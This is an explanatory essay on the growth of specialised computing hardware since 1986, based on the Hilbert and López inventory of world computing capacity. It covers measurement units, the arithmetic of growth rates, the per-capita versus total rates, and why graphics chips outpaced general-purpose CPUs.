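# The growth of application-specific computing hardware since 1986 and what it implies for the world's total compute

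## Specialised chips, computing capacity and growth rates

Application-specific computing hardware consists of chips built for one kind of task, such as drawing images on a screen, controlling a car's engine or turning the signal on a phone line into data. General-purpose computers, such as PCs, servers and phones, run whatever program their user picks. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) reports that the computing capacity of application-specific hardware grew 86% a year between 1986 and 2007, compared with 61% for general-purpose computers, and that the general-purpose share of the total had fallen to 3% by 2007.

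That inventory stops in 2007. It leaves open what such fast growth implies for the world's total computing power since then, and how much of that total is useful for training and running AI systems. Published estimates differ by large factors, partly because researchers counted different things in different units.

### Chips for any task and chips for one

A PC's main processor, or central processing unit (CPU), works through a list of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another place in the list if some condition holds. The same chip can edit a letter or play a film, depending on the list. This flexibility uses extra energy. According to *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020), fetching and interpreting an instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as a simple operation such as addition. A chip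 wired for a particular task avoids most of that overhead but is useless for nearly everything else.

A typical example is the signal processor in a modem, which converts between analogue waves on the line and digital data, repeating the same few calculations for as long as the modem is on. A microcontroller in a car is a small processor that runs one program to read sensors and switch things on and off. A graphics card calculates the colour of every pixel on the screen many times a second.

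Hilbert and López classify hardware as general-purpose if a person can choose what it does, and as application-specific if it sits inside another device doing a fixed job. The rule is workable, but it splits a single PC between the two totals, with the CPU counted as general-purpose and the graphics chip as application-specific. Microcontrollers are also hard to classify, because electronically they are just small CPUs. Dally and his co-authors count the embedded processor of a washing machine as general-purpose, while Hilbert and López count the microcontroller of a microwave oven as application-specific. Neither choice is wrong, but anyone combining figures from two sources has to check how each one classifies microcontrollers.

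Graphics chips are the hardest to classify because they became programmable during the period being counted. A PC graphics card of 1998, such as Nvidia's RIVA TNT, only drew images. The CPU supplied the corners of each triangle, already placed on the screen, and the card filled in the depth and colour of each dot inside it. The GeForce 256 of 1999 took over the work on the corners too, but *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021) describes it as still a hardwired pipeline, and it could not have run a weather model in any ordinary sense. Manufacturers made these chips programmable step by step after 2000, and today's graphics processing units (GPUs) are application-specific mostly in origin. Nvidia's *Introduction* to CUDA, its system for programming them, now presents them as open to any computational workload. That somewhat overstates their range,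 because a GPU excels at work that splits into thousands of pieces to be done side by side but is slower than a CPU at a single chain of steps.

Specialisation is better treated as a matter of degree than as a choice between two categories. Dally, Turakhia and Han programmed the same gene-alignment method on several types of hardware and compared the work done per unit of energy. A GPU took them one day to program and was 25 times as efficient as a CPU. An FPGA, a chip with rewirable logic, took two months and was four times as efficient as the GPU. Turning that design into a fixed chip would improve efficiency by another factor of 16, but the one-off design cost would be high and the chip's task could not be changed afterwards.

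AI chips fall somewhere in the middle of this scale. An AI chip is a data-centre processor designed or mainly sold for machine learning, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *AI Chips*, published by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes them as fast and efficient at AI calculations in exchange for being slow and inefficient at others.

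### What "capacity" means

The basic sum is simple. For each type of device, multiply the number in existence by the performance of one, then add up the types:

capacity = Σ (number of devices × performance per device)

A million PCs that each execute a billion instructions per second and ten million microcontrollers that each execute ten million have a combined capacity of 10^15 + 10^14 = 1.1 × 10^15 instructions per second. Although there are ten times as many microcontrollers as PCs, they contribute only a tenth as much capacity. Where nobody has counted the devices, one can instead multiply the dollars spent on them by price-performance, the computing capacity that one dollar buys. Hilbert and López present the two methods as alternatives and think the choice usually depends on which records exist. The methods should agree when applied to the same hardware, so each can be used to check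 the other.

The result is *installed capacity*, which is what all existing devices could compute if they ran at full speed all the time. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by …*, describes it "as if all computers ran all the time". *Effective capacity* counts only the time the devices are in use. For general-purpose computers, Hilbert and López estimate it at only 6–9% of installed capacity. Even that overstates the computing actually done, because it is based on the hours people report spending at their computers, and a PC does very little computing while someone writes a letter on it.

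They made no such estimate for application-specific chips, so the 86% growth rate and the 97% share describe the chips' capacity rather than their actual use. For example, a graphics card counts at full capacity even if the PC it is in is switched off for 20 hours a day.

One more distinction concerns time. The *stock* is all the capacity in existence at a given moment, whether the chips are new or ten years old. *Additions* are the capacity newly sold in a period, say a quarter or a year. This year's stock is last year's stock plus additions, minus whatever owners have scrapped. (A running total of sales, which is what much of the data on AI chips offers, equals the stock only as long as few of the chips have been thrown away.)

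The stock of computing capacity and the additions to it can grow at quite different rates. If a country starts from nothing and installs one unit of capacity every year, additions do not grow at all, yet the stock goes 1, 2, 3, 4, growing by 100%, then 50%, then 33%. If additions instead multiply by 2.5 every year (1, 2.5, 6.25, 15.6), the stock goes 1, 3.5, 9.75, 25.4. It grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold, approaching the growth rate of additions. The 1986–2007 rates refer to the stock, while the best current figure for AI chips refers to additions. *AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, reports that the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

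### Instructions and floating-point operations

Performance needs a unit, and here the older and newer data part ways.

The 1986–2007 figures are in *instructions per second* (IPS), or millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An instruction is one step that a processor carries out. Processors of different designs get different amounts done in a step, so engineers usually rate them by timing a standard test program. Hilbert and López, in the second part of their article, chose ratings from the Dhrystone 1.1 test. They acknowledge that MIPS can favour some computer designs over others, but they used it because most of the records from the 1980s and 1990s are in MIPS, and because the main alternative, the SPEC tests, changed so often that scores from different years are not comparable. The unit also leaves out progress in software. Better algorithms allowed a million instructions in 2007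 to accomplish things that a million instructions in 1986 could not.

Graphics and AI chips are rated in *floating-point operations per second* (FLOP/s). A floating-point number is a string of digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation, and one operation adds or multiplies two such numbers. The rating depends on how many bits each number takes up. According to Dally, Keckler and Kirk, Nvidia's 2016 Pascal chip performed 10.6 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 21.3 trillion on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI notes in its hardware data that AI developers have moved towards shorter formats over the years. A data series that switches to a shorter format partway through can therefore double even if the chips are no faster.

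A third unit, the *H100-equivalent*, has become common for AI chips. It is the computing capacity of one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, or about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* instead bases the conversion on 8-bit operations, for which the H100's specification is 1,979 trillion per second, roughly twice the 16-bit figure.

IPS cannot be converted exactly into FLOP/s, because the number of floating-point operations in an instruction varies. A jump to another place in the program contains none, and an ordinary addition of two floating-point numbers contains one. Nvidia's 2017 Volta chip has an instruction that multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third, which Dally and his co-authors point out in two papers performs 128 operations. A billion instructions per second could therefore be zero or 128 billion FLOP/s, depending on the instructions.

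Even the count of operations depends partly on convention. Folding@home, which runs protein simulations on volunteers' computers, publishes two FLOP counts for the same work. Its GPU count treats a function such as a sine or an exponential as a single operation, while its count for PC processors treats it as more than one and gives a total about twice as high.

This matters for the historical record because Hilbert and López converted the ratings of graphics chips from FLOP/s to MIPS, and graphics chips supplied most of the world total from the mid-1990s on. Grace (2016), in a post for the research project AI Impacts, converted in the other direction and treated the two units as roughly equal. That is accurate enough for the estimates she was examining, which spanned a factor of a hundred, but not for deciding whether one total is twice another. Conversion errors affect growth rates less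 than levels, because an error of the same factor in every year cancels out. The factor stays the same only if the chips stay alike, however, and an instruction on a recent GPU can perform far more arithmetic than one on its predecessors.

### Growth rates, doubling and tripling

Let C0 be the capacity at the start and g the annual growth rate, written as a fraction (0.86 for 86%). After t years the capacity is

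C(t) = C0 (1 + g)^t

Setting C(t) equal to twice or three times C0 and solving for t gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

tripling time = ln 3 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 86% a year, capacity doubles in 1.12 years, or about 13 months, and triples in 1.77 years. At 61% it takes 1.46 years to double and 2.31 to triple. The two rates do not look very far apart, but over the 21 years from 1986 to 2007 the first multiplies capacity by about 457,000 and the second by about 22,000.

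Some sources give growth as a multiple instead of a percentage. Growth of "2.5× a year" means 1 + g = 2.5, so g is 150%, not 250%. The doubling time is then ln 2 / ln 2.5 = 0.76 years, or about nine months, which matches the doubling time Epoch AI gives for new AI computing capacity.

Solving the first formula for g gives the growth rate from two measurements: g = (C(t)/C0)^(1/t) − 1. The calculation uses only the first and last values, so it gives the constant rate that would have led from one to the other. Actual growth may have been much more uneven.

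Hilbert splits the 86% annual growth into 14% from more devices and 63% from better ones. The percentages add up to only 77% because growth factors multiply (1.14 × 1.63 ≈ 1.86).

In March 2016, Grace combined an estimate of the world's computing capacity for February 2014 with a long-term growth rate of 85% a year, which suggested that the total "should have tripled by now". The arithmetic is correct, because tripling at that rate takes 1.79 years and slightly more than two had passed. Whether hardware was still growing at 85% a year is an empirical question that the calculation can't answer.

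### When one part grows faster than the other

In the second step of her inference, she applied the 85% rate, which covered only application-specific hardware, to all hardware, because application-specific hardware made up 97% of the total. An invented example shows when such a step is legitimate. Suppose that out of a total of 100 units, 90 grow by 50% a year and 10 double every year.

| Year | Slower part | Faster part | Faster part's share | Growth of the total over the next year |
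|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 5 | 683 | 320 | 32% | 66% |
| 10 | 5,190 | 10,240 | 66% | 83% |
| 15 | 39,410 | 327,680 | 89% | 95% |
| 20 | 299,273 | 10,485,760 | 97% | 99% |

The last column, the growth rate of the total, is the average of the two parts' rates, each weighted by that part's share at the start of the year. In year 0 this gives 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%. As the faster part's share rises, the total's rate climbs towards 100% without ever reaching it, although each part's own rate stays constant. Someone who saw only the total might attribute the 20 years of acceleration to a change in technology, when part or all of it can come from the changing mix.

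Application-specific capacity grew by 86% a year and general-purpose capacity by 61%, so the ratio of the first to the second rose by a factor of 1.86/1.61, or about 1.16, each year. Hilbert and López put the application-specific share at 59% in 1986. After 21 years of growth at these rates, that share would be roughly 97%, which is the figure they report for 2007.

Using the specialised rate for the world total was therefore reasonable, provided that rate lasted. But because application-specific hardware made up almost all of the total, any slowdown in its growth would also have slowed the total. If application-specific capacity had stopped growing at the end of 2007 while general-purpose capacity kept growing at 61% a year, the world total would have risen by less than 2% in 2008.

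## The first inventory of the world's computing capacity, 1986 to 2007

The inventory, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), first appeared in *Science* in February 2011. It tracked 60 technologies, from newspapers to supercomputers, and covered storage and communication as well as computing. In a press release from his university, USC's *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011), Hilbert presented it as the first study to quantify humankind's ability to handle information. Ithiel de Sola Pool had earlier estimated how many words 17 American media carried between 1960 and 1977, and a group at Berkeley had estimated how much new information the world produced in the years around 2000, but neither measured computing power.

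The *Science* article is short. The authors explained and defended their choices in the two-part article of 2012. *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* (López and Hilbert, 2012) documents their more than 1,100 sources in an appendix of about 300 pages.

### How Hilbert and López counted

About 300 of the sources concern computing. They include the TOP500 list of supercomputers, two collections of speed ratings for personal and professional computers, and manufacturers' sales figures and specifications.

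The machines in use in any year differ in age and speed, so multiplying the number of devices by the performance of a new one would overstate their total capacity. If half of all PCs are new and the other half are three years old and run at a quarter of the speed, the average PC has 62.5% of a new one's performance. Rating them all as new would overstate the total by 60%. Hilbert and López therefore built up each year's stock from the purchases of earlier years and rated the machines bought in each year at their own performance.

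The researchers filled gaps in the records by linear or exponential interpolation. Where sources contradicted each other, they looked for a reasonable middle value. Where they lacked figures for particular countries, they used at least two typical profiles, one for the developed members of the OECD and one for the rest of the world. These methods are common in global statistics, but the articles give no margins of error for the resulting totals.

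For general-purpose computing, the inventory covers six families of devices: PCs (including laptops), servers and mainframes, supercomputers, videogame consoles, mobile phones and handheld organisers, and pocket calculators. Hilbert and López consider that list complete. For application-specific computing, they sampled only three families: digital signal processors, microcontrollers and graphics processors. The signal processors alone are found in CD and DVD players, cameras, modems, satellite navigation devices, printers, radios and telephones. Mobile phones and PCs contribute to both totals.

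The authors admit that application-specific computing has no natural boundary, since in theory every dice cup and roulette wheel is an application-specific random number generator. They also left out simple logic circuits and various other semiconductors. They argue that three prominent families are enough because they only wanted to show that application-specific capacity exceeds general-purpose capacity and that the gap is growing. This reasoning holds for a comparison of sizes, since adding more chips could only make the larger side larger, but it is weaker for a growth rate, because the capacity of the missing chips may have grown faster or slower than that of the chips in the sample.

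Hilbert and López published totals for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. They settled for four years because measuring storage and communication required statistics on how strongly people compressed their data, and those were scarce. Computing had little to do with the choice. According to Hilbert and López, 2007 was the last year with reliable global statistics, and three equal periods are the minimum for seeing the shape of the growth. Hilbert's later *Information & Communication Quantity* extends the storage and communication totals to 2014, but not the computing totals.

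### The totals and the growth rates

In 1986 the devices in the inventory could together execute 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second (730 tera-IPS). The total rose to 2.25 × 10^16 (22.5 peta-IPS) in 1993, 1.8 × 10^18 (1.8 exa-IPS) in 2000 and 1.96 × 10^20 (196 exa-IPS) in 2007.

These totals come from the 2012 article. The early online version of the *Science* article gives separate figures for the two groups. Leitl (2011), in *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*, copied that version to a mailing list about computer clusters. The two publications agree. For 1986, for example, 3.0 × 10^14 general-purpose and 4.3 × 10^14 application-specific instructions per second add up to the 2012 article's total of 7.3 × 10^14.

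| Year | General-purpose (IPS) | Application-specific (IPS) | Total (IPS) | General-purpose share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10^14 | 4.3 × 10^14 | 7.3 × 10^14 | 41% |
| 1993 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 20% |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 16% |
| 2007 | 6.4 × 10^18 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 1.96 × 10^20 | 3% |

The application-specific values for 1993 and 2000 are the total minus the general-purpose part. The *Science* article dates the second general-purpose figure to the early 1990s, which is assumed in the table to mean 1993.

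The first and last rows are enough to check the published growth rates:

general-purpose: (6.4 × 10^18 / 3.0 × 10^14)^(1/21) − 1 = 21,333^(1/21) − 1 ≈ 61%

application-specific: (1.9 × 10^20 / 4.3 × 10^14)^(1/21) − 1 ≈ 442,000^(1/21) − 1 ≈ 86%

total: (1.96 × 10^20 / 7.3 × 10^14)^(1/21) − 1 ≈ 268,000^(1/21) − 1 ≈ 81%

Both published rates are correct. Computing grew much faster than anything else in the inventory. Hilbert and López put annual growth at 28% for telecommunication, 25% for storage and 7% for broadcasting, while the world economy grew by 6%.

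The rows in between show how uneven the growth was.

| Period | General-purpose | Application-specific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1993 | 47% | 71% | 63% |
| 1993–2000 | 82% | 88% | 87% |
| 2000–2007 | 56% | 100% | 95% |

General-purpose computing capacity grew rapidly in the 1990s, when PCs became its main source. In 1986 pocket calculators supplied 41% of general-purpose capacity, or about a sixth of the world's total computing capacity. By 2000 PCs supplied 86% of general-purpose capacity. Their share fell to 66% in 2007, when videogame consoles supplied 25% and mobile phones 6%.

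The *Science* article also measures this boom by dividing each year's general-purpose capacity by the sum of all earlier years' capacity since 1977. If capacity grows at a steady rate g, the earlier years add up to C/(1 + g) + C/(1 + g)^2 + … = C/g, where C is the current year's capacity. The ratio then equals g, so it works as a smoothed growth rate. It was about 40% until the early 1990s, peaked at 88% in 1998 and then fell to around 60%.

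Application-specific capacity grew faster in each period than in the one before, with no such peak, and roughly doubled every year between 2000 and 2007. The 86% annual rate is therefore an average over a period of acceleration, and anyone projecting from 2007 has to choose between the average and the more recent rate. Over seven years, the average rate multiplies capacity by 77 and the more recent rate by 128.

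### What graphics chips contributed

Microcontrollers provided most of the world's computing capacity until graphics processors overtook them in the mid-1990s. According to the text that Leitl copied, microcontrollers made up 90% of the application-specific sample in 1986, and graphics processors made up 97% of it in 2007.

The published inventory does not give the combined capacity of microcontrollers and signal processors, but it can be calculated from these two percentages. If graphics processors had 97% of 1.9 × 10^20 IPS in 2007, the other two families had about 5.7 × 10^18, slightly less than the 6.4 × 10^18 of general-purpose computers. In 1986 they had between 3.9 and 4.3 × 10^14, depending on how much of the remaining tenth belonged to graphics. Their combined capacity therefore grew by 57 or 58% a year, a little more slowly than that of general-purpose computers.

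Graphics processors provided at most a tenth of the sample's computing capacity in 1986, or 4.3 × 10^13 IPS. To reach 1.8 × 10^20 IPS in 2007, their capacity had to grow by an average of at least 107% a year.

The whole difference between 61% and 86% comes from graphics chips. Without them, general-purpose computers would still have made up 53% of the total in 2007. The 86% also describes neither part of the group well, because it averages one part that grew by less than 60% a year with another that more than doubled every year. As graphics chips displaced microcontrollers within the group, the group's growth rate moved towards that of graphics chips, which explains much of the acceleration in the table.

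Hilbert and López infer that computers can process more information among themselves, through embedded chips, than people can compute with their machines. That is a fair description of 1986, when the embedded chips were mostly hidden microcontrollers that ran appliances, but it fits 2007 less well because nearly all of the application-specific capacity then belonged to chips that draw images for people to look at.

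### Why some accounts give 58% and 83%

Many accounts of the inventory give lower growth rates. In 2011, the technology blog The Technium reported that computing capacity was increasing "at 58% annually", a figure from the abstract of the *Science* article. The corresponding rate for application-specific hardware is 83%. A year later, the same researchers reported rates of 61% and 86%.

The computing totals were not revised between the two publications. The group figures published in 2011 add up to the totals published in 2012 for both 1986 and 2007. The appendix was updated in between, however, and the estimate of the information stored in 2007 rose from 295 to 309 exabytes.

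The explanation is in the body of the *Science* article, where both rates refer to capacity per capita. The abstract omits "per capita" and gives only a growth rate of 58% a year for general-purpose computing capacity.

Population growth accounts for the difference, as the article's own figures confirm. It puts the information stored in 1986 at 2.6 exabytes, or 539 megabytes per person, which implies 4.8 billion people. For 2007 it gives 404 billion CD-ROMs' worth, or almost 61 per person, which implies 6.6 billion. That is growth of about 1.5% a year. Growth factors divide, so the rates per head should be

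general-purpose: 1.607 / 1.015 ≈ 1.58

application-specific: 1.857 / 1.015 ≈ 1.83

which are the published 58% and 83%. The doubling times in the *Science* article, 18 months for general-purpose and 14 months for application-specific capacity, are per head too.

The rates per head measure growth in computing capacity for the average person, and the higher pair measures growth in the world's total. A projection of the world total should use the higher pair, and the 85% that Grace used in 2016 is close enough to it. Using the per-head rate of 83% would make the result about 15% too low after ten years, which is a small error compared with the others in such a projection.

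### Criticism of the unit

MIPS is the weakest part of the method. The *Science* article largely acknowledges this, describing the basis of its computing estimates as "less solid" than that of its storage and communication estimates. Computation has no measure comparable to Claude Shannon's bit, the unit of information, which has a precise mathematical definition and does not depend on the machine.

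According to Hilbert and López, the bias towards certain computer designs arises because a MIPS rating depends on factors such as the processor's architecture and the computer's input and output speed. They do not claim that MIPS is theoretically superior to other units. They also point to a study of business servers by James Short, Roger Bohn and Chaitanya Baru, who measured the bytes that a server processes per transaction. Unlike MIPS, that approach has the advantage of expressing computing in the same unit as storage and communication.

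The authors would have liked to include improvements in software, as they did for storage, where better compression fits more information onto the same disk. Computer scientists know quite precisely how fast most algorithms are, but nobody had recorded how often the world's machines run each of them, for instance how much of a PC's time goes into sorting and how much into multiplying matrices. The omission is not trivial, since the authors estimate that doubling an algorithm's speed is worth about a year and a half of progress in hardware.

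A further difficulty is that the performance of application-specific chips is often not straightforward to express in MIPS, as the *Science* article acknowledges. BDTI, a company that tests signal processors, describes fair comparisons between different families of these processors as difficult, even though they all do similar work. Comparing a signal processor with a PC is harder still.

Only large errors of this kind would change the growth rates much. Over 21 years, an error of a factor of two at one end of the series changes the annual growth factor by 3.4%, since 2^(1/21) is 1.034. If the application-specific total for 2007 were twice too high, true growth would have been about 80% a year instead of 86%. If the 1986 total were twice too high, true growth would have been 92% a year.

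### The ratings of graphics chips

Graphics chips account for 97% of the application-specific total for 2007, so the result depends above all on how Hilbert and López rated them. They mention their conversion from FLOP/s to MIPS only in a parenthesis and do not give the factor.

The translated ratings may be too high because the FLOP/s rating of a graphics chip is usually a theoretical peak, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy in every cycle. A Dhrystone rating, by contrast, includes all the delays while the test program runs. For older cards, the translated ratings could instead be too low, since much of the work of a hardwired graphics chip does not consist of floating-point operations.

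One can at least calculate how much depends on the factor. The following table divides the 2007 capacity of the graphics chips by various amounts and leaves everything else unchanged. It does not account for the chips' small share in 1986.

| If graphics chips were overrated by a factor of | General-purpose share in 2007 | Growth of application-specific capacity, 1986–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as published) | 3% | 86% |
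| 2 | 6% | 80% |
| 10 | 21% | 68% |
| 100 | 46% | 59% |

The error in the graphics figures distorts the growth rate because it affects only the end of the series, by which time the group had shifted from mostly microcontrollers to mostly graphics chips.

The inventory's main claim still holds, because application-specific capacity would exceed general-purpose capacity in 2007 unless the graphics ratings were too high by a factor of more than about 260. The numbers that later writers took from the inventory are more sensitive to error. If the ratings were ten times too high, general-purpose computers would have held about a fifth of the world's capacity instead of a thirtieth, and the two groups' growth rates would have differed by only seven percentage points.

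### The chips outside the sample

The incomplete sample has the opposite effect on the application-specific total. It makes the published figure too low by the capacity of the omitted chips, so the two errors may partly offset each other.

Omitting many slow-growing chips makes the estimate of capacity too low but the growth rate too high. Suppose that the omitted chips had as much capacity as the sampled ones in 1986, and that their capacity then grew by 57% a year, like that of microcontrollers and signal processors. The true application-specific capacity would have been 8.6 × 10^14 IPS in 1986, twice the published figure, but only 3% above the published figure in 2007. It would have grown by 80% a year. The published rate would be too low only if the omitted chips' capacity grew faster than that of the sampled chips, a group dominated by graphics processors.

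### Installed and effective capacity

All these figures are for installed capacity. People used only an estimated 6–9% of the installed general-purpose capacity, and counting only this effective capacity changes the ranking of the machines, because servers and supercomputers run for many hours a day while most PCs and consoles stand idle. In 2007 servers and mainframes had 3% of installed general-purpose capacity but 11% of effective capacity. Supercomputers had 0.3% of installed capacity and 4% of effective capacity, while PCs had 66% and 52%. The contrast was greater in 1986, when servers and mainframes accounted for 89% of effective capacity even though pocket calculators alone had 41% of installed capacity.

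Hilbert and López call these figures "gross" because a processor is busy for only part of the time people spend at a device. They had no measurements of how busy processors were, but they had some for internet connections. People reported being online for 96 minutes a day, while the traffic that network operators measured would have taken only about nine minutes a day at the full speed of an average connection. If processors idled as much as internet connections did, people would have used less than 1% of general-purpose capacity.

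Later accounts have sometimes mistaken computing capacity for computation performed. Naik (2014), in notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the general-purpose share as a fraction of the "computation done". He also calls the other group application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). That term normally refers to chips designed to order for one use, but the group includes microcontrollers and graphics processors, which are mostly standard products sold to many customers.

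It is hard to guess how much the application-specific chips actually computed. General-purpose computers in 2007 had an effective capacity of about 0.4 to 0.6 × 10^18 instructions per second, which is 6–9% of 6.4 × 10^18. The application-specific chips would have matched that by running at full load for 0.2 to 0.3% of the time, or roughly three to four and a half minutes a day. Graphics cards in PCs used for 3D games must have done far more than that, but the graphics chip in an office PC had very little to calculate when displaying letters and spreadsheets and may well have done less.

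## Why specialised hardware outgrew general-purpose computers

The capacity of a group of chips grows when people install more of them and when the average chip gets faster. Hilbert separated the two causes with a simple identity:

growth factor of capacity = growth factor of the number of devices × growth factor of performance per device

For the inventory's three periods and for the whole 21 years, it gives these annual growth rates:

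| | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 | 1986–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-specific: number of devices | 16% | 15% | 11% | 14% |
| Application-specific: performance per device | 47% | 63% | 81% | 63% |
| Application-specific: capacity | 70% | 87% | 101% | 86% |
| General-purpose: number of devices | 8% | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| General-purpose: performance per device | 36% | 70% | 42% | 49% |
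| General-purpose: capacity | 47% | 82% | 56% | 61% |

Some of the capacity rates differ by a point from those calculated above, which started from rounded totals.

Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add up, and each cause's share of the growth is its share of the logarithm. For application-specific hardware from 1986 to 2007:

more devices: ln 1.14 / ln 1.86 = 0.131 / 0.621 ≈ 21%

better devices: ln 1.63 / ln 1.86 = 0.489 / 0.621 ≈ 79%

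About four fifths of the growth therefore came from better hardware. The same calculation gives a slightly higher share, 84%, for general-purpose computers. Faster improvement per device explains a little over three fifths of the gap in growth between the two groups, and faster growth in the number of devices explains the rest.

Between 1993 and 2000 the average general-purpose computer improved faster than the average specialised chip, by 70% a year against 63%. Total application-specific capacity still grew faster in those years, but only because the number of chips rose by 15% a year and the number of computers by 7%. Specialised chips improved faster than general-purpose computers in the first and last periods, and by a much larger margin in the last.

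One sentence in Hilbert's article gives 86% and 61% as growth rates for the number of devices, but his own table shows that they are growth rates for capacity. The number of devices could not have grown that fast. Even if the world had 50 billion application-specific chips in 2007, the maximum on his chart's axis, growth of 86% a year would mean that it had only about 110,000 in 1986.

Performance per device is an average over very different chips, so it can rise when the mix changes even if no chip improves. Suppose nine microcontrollers each have a capacity of 1 and one graphics chip has a capacity of 100. The average is 10.9. If a second graphics chip replaces one of the microcontrollers, the average rises to 20.8. Some of the 63% probably comes from such a shift towards graphics chips, which Hilbert names as the main reason for the rapid improvement of specialised hardware. Similarly,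 part of the 70% among general-purpose computers in the 1990s may come from PCs replacing pocket calculators.

### The cost of following instructions

Fetching and interpreting instructions takes up most of a CPU's energy. Dally and colleagues report that adding two 32-bit integers takes 63 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) on a 28-nanometre chip. Executing an add instruction on the ARM A-15, a CPU of the same generation, takes more than 250,000 femtojoules.

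A simple processor, which executes instructions strictly in order, spends over 90% of its energy on this overhead. A modern "out-of-order" processor spends over 99.9%. It looks ahead in the program for instructions that it can start early. It also predicts which way each jump will go to avoid waiting, and discards the resulting work if the prediction is wrong.

A specialised chip can leave out nearly all of this. Dally and his co-authors built Darwin, an accelerator for comparing gene sequences, and compared it with an Intel Xeon server processor. For the central step in comparing two sequences, the Xeon needs about 35 arithmetic and logical operations and 15 memory accesses, using 37 clock cycles and 81 nanojoules in total. Darwin does the same step in one cycle with 3.1 picojoules, about 26,000 times less energy, even though its manufacturing technology is three generations older. A tenth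 of that energy goes into the calculation and the rest into storing a single small result.

The saving in clock cycles makes each of Darwin's processing elements 37 times as fast as the Xeon at this step. Each element takes up only 0.004 square millimetres, so the designers could fit 4,096 of them on the chip. Running them in parallel multiplies the speed by a further 4,034, for a total speed-up of about 150,000 times.

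This explains why a specialised chip can be far ahead of a CPU, but not why its lead should grow. A designer can remove the overhead only once. If a specialised chip is 100 times as fast as a CPU and both then improve by 40% a year, it is still 100 times as fast 20 years later. The lead grows only if the CPU's overhead rises or the specialised chip gains more from each new generation of transistors. CPU overhead did rise to some extent, since the move from simple to out-of-order processors cut the share of energy that does useful work from somewhat under a tenth to under a thousandth. For graphics chips, the larger gains from each new generation mattered more.

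The argument also does not apply to the whole application-specific group. Microcontrollers, which dominated the group in 1986, are small CPUs that fetch and decode instructions like any other CPU. Signal processors are more specialised. BDTI's 2008 lecture *Processors for Embedded Digital Signal Processing* lists parallel execution units and dedicated hardware for common functions among their typical features. Yet the combined capacity of microcontrollers and signal processors grew more slowly than that of general-purpose computers.

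A likely reason signal processors improved more slowly than game chips is that their jobs stayed much the same. A modem's signal processor has to keep up with the phone line, and there is little point in making it ten times faster than the line. When transistors get cheaper, the manufacturer can sell the same performance for less. Extra speed can still be useful. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a faster signal processor in a CD player can correct more errors, so the player can withstand harder bumps. But correcting more errors doesn't help once the listener hears none. Game designers, by contrast, could always use a faster chip for a higher resolution, more frames per second or a more realistic scene.

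### Why graphics chips could use every new transistor

CPU and graphics chip makers draw on the same advances in manufacturing. In the mid-2000s, Owens's *Streaming Architectures and Technology Trends* put the annual gains at about 50% more transistors per chip and 15% more speed per transistor, which together allow about 71% more computation per chip.

CPUs turned only part of this 71% yearly gain into performance. *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2007) reports that CPU performance grew by roughly 40% a year. Graphics chips improved by about 70% a year when measured in pixels drawn per second, and by about 130% when measured in vertices, the corners of the triangles that make up a scene. They therefore roughly matched the 71% gain on one measure and exceeded it on the other. A chip's performance can grow faster than 71% a year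 for a while if its designers give arithmetic a larger share of the area, or if they make the chip bigger and let it draw more power.

Graphics chips outgrew general-purpose processors because graphics involves a great deal of work that is easy to divide. To draw a frame, the chip calculates a colour for each pixel of each triangle, and no pixel's colour depends on another's. A chip with 48 pixel processors, such as ATI's Radeon X1900 XTX, can therefore work on 48 pixels at once. If the next generation of transistors makes room for 96 processors, the chip can work on 96 pixels at once without any change to the game. Owens, Houston and colleagues describe real-time graphics as needing billions of pixels a second and hundreds of operations or more for each. Even one billion pixels a second at 200 operations each requires 2 × 10^11 operations per second.

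Ordinary programs offer far less to do in parallel. A word processor mostly follows references from one place in memory to another, and each step needs the result of the one before, so extra arithmetic units would sit idle. CPU designers instead used their transistors to find the few neighbouring instructions that can run at the same time, and to build caches, small memories that keep recently used data close at hand. Both made programs faster, but each added transistor brought a smaller gain.

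Amdahl's law describes the limit. If a fraction p of a program's work can run in parallel on n processors and the rest cannot, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If half of a program's work can be done in parallel, the program runs only 1.9 times as fast on 16 processors as on one. If 90% can, it runs 6.4 times as fast. The speed-up approaches 16 only when nearly all of the work can be done in parallel, as in drawing pixels.

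Memory widened the gap further. Owens expected the amount of data that memory chips deliver per second to grow by 25% a year, but the delay before the first piece arrives to improve by only 5% a year. A CPU program that needs a value before it can continue must wait for it, while a graphics chip can work on other pixels in the meantime, so its performance depends on the amount of data delivered per second.

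CPUs nevertheless improved quickly until the early 2000s. The National Academies' *Computer and Semiconductor Technology Trends and Implications* reports that the performance of a single processor core doubled about every two years, or 41% a year, which agrees with the factor of 1.4. Much of the gain came from higher clock speeds, which required more power. The fastest microprocessors used 5 to 10 watts in 1990 and 100 to 150 watts in 2004, when manufacturers could no longer remove the heat. They then put several cores on each chip, but programs written for one core gained little from the others.

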